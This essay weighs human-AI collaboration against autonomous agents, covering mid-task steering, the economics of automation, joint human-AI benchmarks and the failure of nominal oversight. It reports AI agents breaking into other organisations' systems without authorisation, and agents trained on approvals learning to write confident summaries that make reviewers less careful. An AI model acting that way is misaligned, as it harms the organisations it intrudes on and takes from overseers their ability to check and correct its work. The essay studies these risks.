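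Unger and Narayanan hope that faster agents will restore "flow", the state of being absorbed in an activity, which many programmers say they have lost since they began supervising agents. This is a hypothesis. Researchers should measure people's work as well as their experience, because a more absorbing tool could make people more likely to overestimate how much it helps, as programmers in METR's study did.

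Continuous steering would let people guide an agent while it works. Under delegation, as Unger and Narayanan describe it, the person sets the task and then waits for the result. They note that coding agents already offer a primitive form of steering. In *Mid-Turn Steering in Codex CLI*, Vaughan (2026) describes how users of OpenAI's coding program can send new instructions while the agent is working. Earlier models sometimes combined the old and new instructions awkwardly, but Vaughan reports that GPT-5.3-Codex does this more naturally and keeps the work it has already done.

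When a user redirects an agent partway through a task, the agent should not always keep the work it has already done. Suppose an agent has changed 12 files when its user says that the program must also run on phones. Some of the changes may still be useful, while others rest on an assumption that is now false. The agent has to work out which changes to keep, and the user has to know enough about its progress to step in before the agent changes 50 more files. Thinking Machines Lab lists this among the problems its grants are meant to address, asking how people can get live updates from long-running agents and redirect them.

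## The case for and against making collaboration the aim

The four main arguments for making collaboration the aim of AI research concern who gains from AI, how researchers measure progress, what people know that models don't, and how much harm an unsupervised agent can do. The arguments for autonomy concern speed, cost and competition. Better models weaken some of the arguments for collaboration and strengthen others, so it matters which one a supporter relies on.

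### Who gains from AI

The economist Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, set out the best-known version of the economic argument. It has five steps:

1. AI can develop in more than one direction. Developers can build machines that copy what people already do, or machines that let people do things they could not do before.
2. Employers can replace people with machines that copy them, which weakens workers' bargaining power. People stay indispensable if the new work needs them as well as the machine.
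3. Wealth brings political influence, so workers who lose their bargaining power may also be unable to change the rules in their favour. This is the trap.
4. Researchers, managers and governments have stronger incentives to replace people than is good for society.
5. Governments should therefore remove those incentives, without slowing the technology down.

Unger and Narayanan argue that AI can develop in different directions, and they reject what they see as a common belief in Silicon Valley that AI has an internal logic favouring automation. They don't oppose automation as such, and they accept that people sometimes resist it out of self-interest, at everyone else's expense.

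Brynjolfsson attributes workers' bargaining power partly to what they know. An employer can't extract an experienced worker's knowledge and sell it, but once a machine has learned it, the machine's owner can copy it, move it and do without her.

He also expects new abilities to be worth more than cheaper versions of old ones. Suppose the ancient Greeks had built machines to do all their work, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. They would have had plenty of leisure, but their health and living standards would still have been far below ours.

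Several incentives favour the goal of building machines that copy people. Researchers like it because a person doing a task proves that the task is possible. Managers can swap a machine into one task and measure the saving without reorganising the business. In the United States, the top federal tax rate in 2021 was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains, so the tax system favoured income from owning machines over income from working.

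One alternative is to automate everything and share the proceeds, but Brynjolfsson argues that people who lived on those proceeds would depend on whoever controlled the machines. He compares this with free trade, whose supporters promised to compensate the losers and then largely didn't. The danger is real, but he may overstate it. Pensioners no longer have bargaining power at work, yet in many democracies they have protected their incomes by voting.

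### When better tools don't raise pay

A tool can make workers better at their jobs and still lower their pay. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of technology by how they affect the value of workers' expertise.

| What the technology does | Example | Value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their existing tasks | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Uncertain |
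| Improves existing machines | A faster cable stripper | Uncertain |
| Takes over workers' tasks | A robot that installs cable | Falls |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | A finger clip that measures oxygen in the blood | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |
| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks, which need specialist installers | Rises |

The cable stripper augments an electrician's work, but it may still lower her earnings because prices change too. Suppose it doubles the length of cable she can install in an hour, and competition then cuts the price per metre by 60%. An hour of her work would then bring in 20% less.

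Pay depends on how scarce expertise is as well as how useful it is. In the United States, school crossing guards typically earn about $40,000 a year, while air traffic controllers earn about $145,000. Both jobs protect lives, but almost anyone can learn the crossing guard's job in a few days.

Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first gives such detailed instructions that an untrained person can do the repair, so airlines stop paying for trained mechanics. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but it also helps beginners compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to service spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workers to undercut. Only the third is unambiguously good for workers, and Acemoglu and colleagues admit that such cases are rare.

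A collaborative interface is not enough on its own to help workers economically. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through each job and checks the result with a camera. Amazon, by contrast, uses a phone app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. The researchers guess that the technology is much the same in both cases, and that the main difference is whether the employer wants to give workers more independence or less.

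Economists will ask why companies need encouragement to help workers if doing so is so profitable. In Stanford HAI's *A Human-Centered Approach to the AI Revolution* (2022), Brynjolfsson answers a similar question by saying that the big payoff does not come from cutting labour costs. This makes the puzzle harder, because companies already have an incentive to seek big payoffs.

Acemoglu and colleagues give a better answer, that managers may care more about their share than about the total. Suppose a business earns 100, of which skilled workers get 40 and shareholders 60. A machine that makes the workers easy to replace cuts the total to 90 and the workers' share to 20. Shareholders now get 70, so they gain even though the business is less productive. Companies also don't bear the full cost of unemployment in the towns around them, and a company that trains people may lose them to a competitor.

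These explanations show that the market could neglect tools that help workers, but not that it does. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that such tools may be less profitable or not yet feasible, and that their evidence on where investment goes is anecdotal. In the abstract of the version issued as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, they say only that market failures "may lead to underinvestment".

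### What companies invent and how people use it

In *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) conclude from their analysis of 24,758 AI patents from the previous decade that automation dominates. Most of the patents concern tasks that people do alone, and hardly any concern tasks that people do together. In health care, for example, more patents cover automated analysis of scans than cover help with planning a particular patient's treatment.

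Patents show what companies invent, but customers may use an invention in several ways. For example, a program that measures arteries in a scan automates one task, and its measurements may also help a cardiologist make better diagnoses. Even if most AI patents are for automation, that doesn't prove that too many are, because nobody knows which mix would be best for society.

Constantinides and Quercia suggest causes besides the desire to cut costs. Augmenting people is difficult, and research on how people use computers often fails to reach products. AI patents cite 13.4% of papers from the main conferences on this research, compared with 25% of papers from fields such as computer vision.

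Anthropic's Economic Index classifies what people do with its Claude models. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that the index now classes 52% of tasks as augmenting, up from 47% in 2025. A task counts as augmenting when the person and the model work on it together, for instance by revising a draft, whether or not the person does better as a result. The index therefore can't show who gains from working this way.

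The style of use also depends on the customer. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of use by businesses that had built Claude into their own software followed automation patterns. Brynjolfsson's account of managers' incentives would predict this, but it could also be because businesses built such software mainly for tasks they already knew they could automate.

The evidence on wages is not yet conclusive. Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers* finds that a 1% increase in exposure to AI at work predicts 0.5% higher hourly wages. It calls this effect minor and suggests that larger effects in opposite directions may partly cancel out.

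The economic argument is therefore strong on why the direction of AI matters to workers, but much weaker on how far the market has gone wrong.

### Testing people and machines together

Kulveit and colleagues partly blame the direction of AI on how researchers measure progress. Most benchmarks, like METR's time horizon, test a model working alone and give it no credit for asking a good question, admitting doubt or teaching someone something. Researchers who compete for the highest score therefore build better replacements for people, even if none of them intend to.

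Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which found that the most accurate model is not always the best teammate. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 cases right and another gets 87, so a benchmark that tests models alone would rank the first higher. The first model's mistakes follow no pattern, so its user can't tell when to overrule it. The second model's 13 mistakes all fall within 20 cases of a type that its user recognises. She handles those 20 herself and gets 16 right, so together they score 96.

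In 2025, Andreas Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed testing people and AI models in pairs. They called the tests "centaur evaluations", after the half-human, half-horse creature of myth. They wanted an economy in which human work stays valuable, and suggested paying online workers to take part, running randomised trials to find out which changes help the pair, and holding permanent competitions. Kulveit and colleagues also expect such tests to make models better at working with people. They point out that safety researchers already test people and models together to find out whether a model helps someone design a biological weapon.

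Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of models working alone, which are essential for things like driverless cars, and add others. They propose three tiers:

1. **Tests of the model alone** are quick and cheap, and show whether it has the basic abilities.
2. **Tests with simulated users** cost more, and let developers compare designs for collaboration.
3. **Tests with real people** are slow and expensive, so developers would use them mainly for systems that are close to release.

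For a first trial, they suggest having programmers fix real faults in open-source software. Some would work alone, some with an AI in real time, and some with an AI that works separately and reports back. The AI would also work alone. Researchers would measure how many faults each group fixed, how long it took, and how often people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. They would also test the programmers without AI before and after the trial to see whether their skills had improved or declined.

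This design could show both augmentation and synergy, which few of the studies of language-model agents could do. The test of skill is just as useful, because a tool that helps people now may leave them less able to work without it.

The main objection is cost. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 390 people in each, so a study with three groups would need about 1,170. Paying each person $50 an hour for four hours would cost about $234,000. The developer might also have released a newer model before the results were ready.

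Kulveit and colleagues reply that few versions of a model would need the third tier, and that researchers could share testing platforms. As examples, they cite a public website where volunteers compare chatbots' answers, and the contractors who recruit patients for drug trials. The website is an imperfect comparison, because choosing the better of two answers takes seconds, while measuring whether someone's work has improved can take hours. Simulated users are cheaper, but Kulveit and colleagues accept that they can't replace real ones. Still, companies that train leading models can afford an occasional trial of this size.

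New benchmarks are less certain to change what companies build. Companies may pursue autonomy because customers pay for it, and then pick benchmarks to match. Kulveit and colleagues do not test how strongly benchmarks steer research. If demand matters more than benchmarks, tests of people and AI together would help buyers choose between products but do little to change the direction of the field.

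### Knowledge that stays with people

Thinking Machines Lab, which builds models for live interaction, argues in *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026) that people have something to contribute because much of the knowledge that work depends on is local and changes constantly. A shopkeeper rearranging her display, for example, knows which customers come in on Fridays and what she wants her shop to be known for. She could not write it all down, and some of it will be out of date next month. A single model that is trained in one place and then stops learning can't capture this knowledge, however intelligent it is.

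The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against central planning in 1945. In his view, planners failed because the knowledge they needed was scattered among millions of people, and being cleverer would not have helped them collect it. Thinking Machines concludes that AI should go to the people who have the knowledge and keep learning from them.

The company concedes that this doesn't apply everywhere. In chess and mathematics, autonomous AI can advance quickly without people, because the goal is fixed and easy to state, and nothing relevant is hidden. It also says that "What a machine does reliably on its own, it should do."

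The concession may cover more than chess and mathematics. A programmer who writes good tests turns a vague request into a fixed goal that an agent can pursue alone. Businesses can also reveal hidden knowledge by recording more of what their staff do. Many trades will therefore have fewer tasks where people know something the machine doesn't, although people who know the trade have to prepare the tests and records.

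Hayek's reasoning also supports decentralising AI more clearly than it supports keeping people involved. A chain could put a separate copy of a model in every shop and let each copy learn from local sales, which would be decentralised but would not need a shopkeeper. Thinking Machines can reply that sales figures don't show the shop's purpose. If the owner wants to stay small and know her customers by name, a model that learns from sales will keep recommending that she do something else. This is a good reason to let people set and revise goals, but a weaker reason to involve them in every step.

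Toyota's experience offers some support. In 2014 it brought expert craftsmen back onto its automated production lines to develop their skills. Mitsuru Kawai, who led the change, said that people need knowledge and skill to teach a machine. Someone who no longer does the work may have nothing new to teach the machine. But one company's policy can't show how common this is. Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells the fine-tuning service Tinker.

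That service is also hard to reconcile with the economic argument. When an employer trains a model on what its staff know, it turns their knowledge into something it owns, which is how Brynjolfsson thinks workers lose their bargaining power. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore include legal protection for workers' expertise among their nine policy proposals. Without that protection, the better staff teach a model, the easier they may be to replace.

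### Handing over control

The safety argument applies even when people have no special knowledge, because it depends on the machine's mistakes. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued that the risk to people grows with the control they hand over. Their scale runs from a model whose output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next to an agent that writes and runs its own code.

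If each step an agent takes has a 1% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one over 50 steps is about 40%. If a person checks the work only at the end, the agent may already have built 40 steps on an early mistake or sent a payment. Checking every ten steps limits how far errors can spread, though it doesn't make them less likely.

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) add in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* that agents state falsehoods convincingly, misread vague instructions and can't be legally responsible for what they do. A person can correct the falsehoods, explain the instructions and answer for the result. Even thorough testing before release doesn't remove the need for that person, because developers design agents to handle situations that nobody has listed. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems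 without authorisation.

### When oversight becomes a formality

This assumes that the person is actually in control. Unger and Narayanan write that in many current systems, the human "in the loop" is involved only at the start and the end.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains how this happens. The user is trying to do her own work while judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them, and it keeps asking for permission. If it asks 200 times a day and she spends a minute on each request, she loses more than three hours. If she spends five seconds on each, she loses only 17 minutes but no longer knows what she is approving.

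Bainbridge's plant operators lost skills through lack of practice, and Mitchell and colleagues expect the same to happen to people who supervise agents. They also describe a danger that industrial controls did not have. If a company trains its agent to treat approval as success, tired reviewers teach it to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries make later reviewers less careful, and the company then trains the agent on their approvals too.

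Nominal oversight can be worse than none if it reassures people who would otherwise have limited what the agent could do. It also undermines Zou and colleagues' point about responsibility, because naming someone as the responsible reviewer gives a company a person to blame without making the agent any safer.

Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies. Reviewers can record their own decisions before seeing the agent's, so that it doesn't influence them. The agent can group related changes for review and pause only before important actions. Employers can rotate reviewers, make them practise the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for speed.

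Employers can also plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the reviewer finds. If she finds 12 of 20, and the agent makes ten serious errors a month, she will probably miss about four of them. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance.

Some people expect users to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for users to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions within a long plan. This difference is important, but the evidence for lasting damage is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on early measurements of brain activity in people writing essays, and they have not tested their remedies together. But there is already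 enough evidence to doubt that an approval button makes a system safe. Asking users for a few decisions that they have the time and knowledge to judge probably offers more protection than asking for hundreds that they can't judge properly.

### The case for autonomy

Critics of collaboration can accept much of this and still conclude that AI should act without people. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that programs that act will outcompete programs that only give advice. An advisory program has to wait for someone to read and follow its advice, so an agent is faster and cheaper. A trading program that needs approval for every order will lose its best trades to one that doesn't. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem.

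If he is right, a company that restricts itself to advisory tools gives competitors that don't an advantage. A voluntary commitment to such tools would therefore be unstable, even if everyone would be safer under it.

The person also becomes more of a bottleneck as agents get faster. Suppose she can properly review 40 actions an hour and the agent can take 400. Either the agent runs at a tenth of its speed or she leaves 90% of its actions unreviewed. Making the agent twice as fast doesn't help in the first case and leaves 95% unreviewed in the second.

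Some tasks are also better done without a person. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, speaking to Stanford HAI, gave firefighting and disaster relief as examples of work in which having a human body is a disadvantage. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together did worse on average than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task than the people were.

Acemoglu and colleagues reply that automation requires near-perfect machines, while a helper can be useful without being reliable. A doctor with a stethoscope makes better diagnoses than one without, even though the stethoscope is fallible. But unlike a stethoscope, an AI that tells the doctor what to conclude can mislead her, so such a helper also needs to be reliable, or at least to make its mistakes easy to recognise.

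Branwen's argument is strongest against tools that wait for permission at every step. It is weaker against an agent that works alone most of the time and asks a question when the answer is worth the delay, as Horvitz proposed. Such an agent may beat one that never asks, because it wastes less time on the wrong job. Competition also depends on who pays for mistakes, because a company that has to pay for the damage its agents do has a reason to keep people involved. If it can leave outsiders to bear the damage, it lacks that reason, so supporters of collaboration then need laws as well as better designs.

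Zou and colleagues give a formula for deciding how much to involve people:

U = V × S − Cₕ − Cₑ

U is the value of the whole system, V the value of a successful task, S the success rate, Cₕ the cost of people's time and Cₑ the cost of errors. In the invented example below, a success is worth 100 and the person's time costs 30 per task.

| Agent | Cost of a failure | Value without a person | Value with a person |
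|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time alone, 95% with a person | 200 | 80 − 40 = 40 | 95 − 30 − 10 = 55 |
| Succeeds 95% alone, 98% with a person | 200 | 95 − 10 = 85 | 98 − 30 − 4 = 64 |
| Succeeds 95% alone, 98% with a person | 2,000 | 95 − 100 = −5 | 98 − 30 − 40 = 28 |

Including the person is worthwhile with the weaker agent, but with the stronger one only if failures are very costly. A reviewer who approves everything is never worth having, because she costs 30 and doesn't change the success rate. Zou and colleagues accept that the best level of human involvement will gradually fall as AI improves. They argue for collaboration now, as Licklider did in 1960, and leave room for more autonomy later.

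The formula includes a person's pay only as a cost. Brynjolfsson sees pay also as the way most people get a share of what the economy produces, and work as a source of their power to defend that share. Better models therefore weaken the safety argument for collaboration on ordinary tasks while making the economic problem more urgent. But keeping someone in a job where she adds nothing would not solve that problem, because an employer who doesn't need her can dismiss her whenever the rules allow. The economic argument supports AI that creates new work for people more strongly than it supports having a person review work that a machine already does well.
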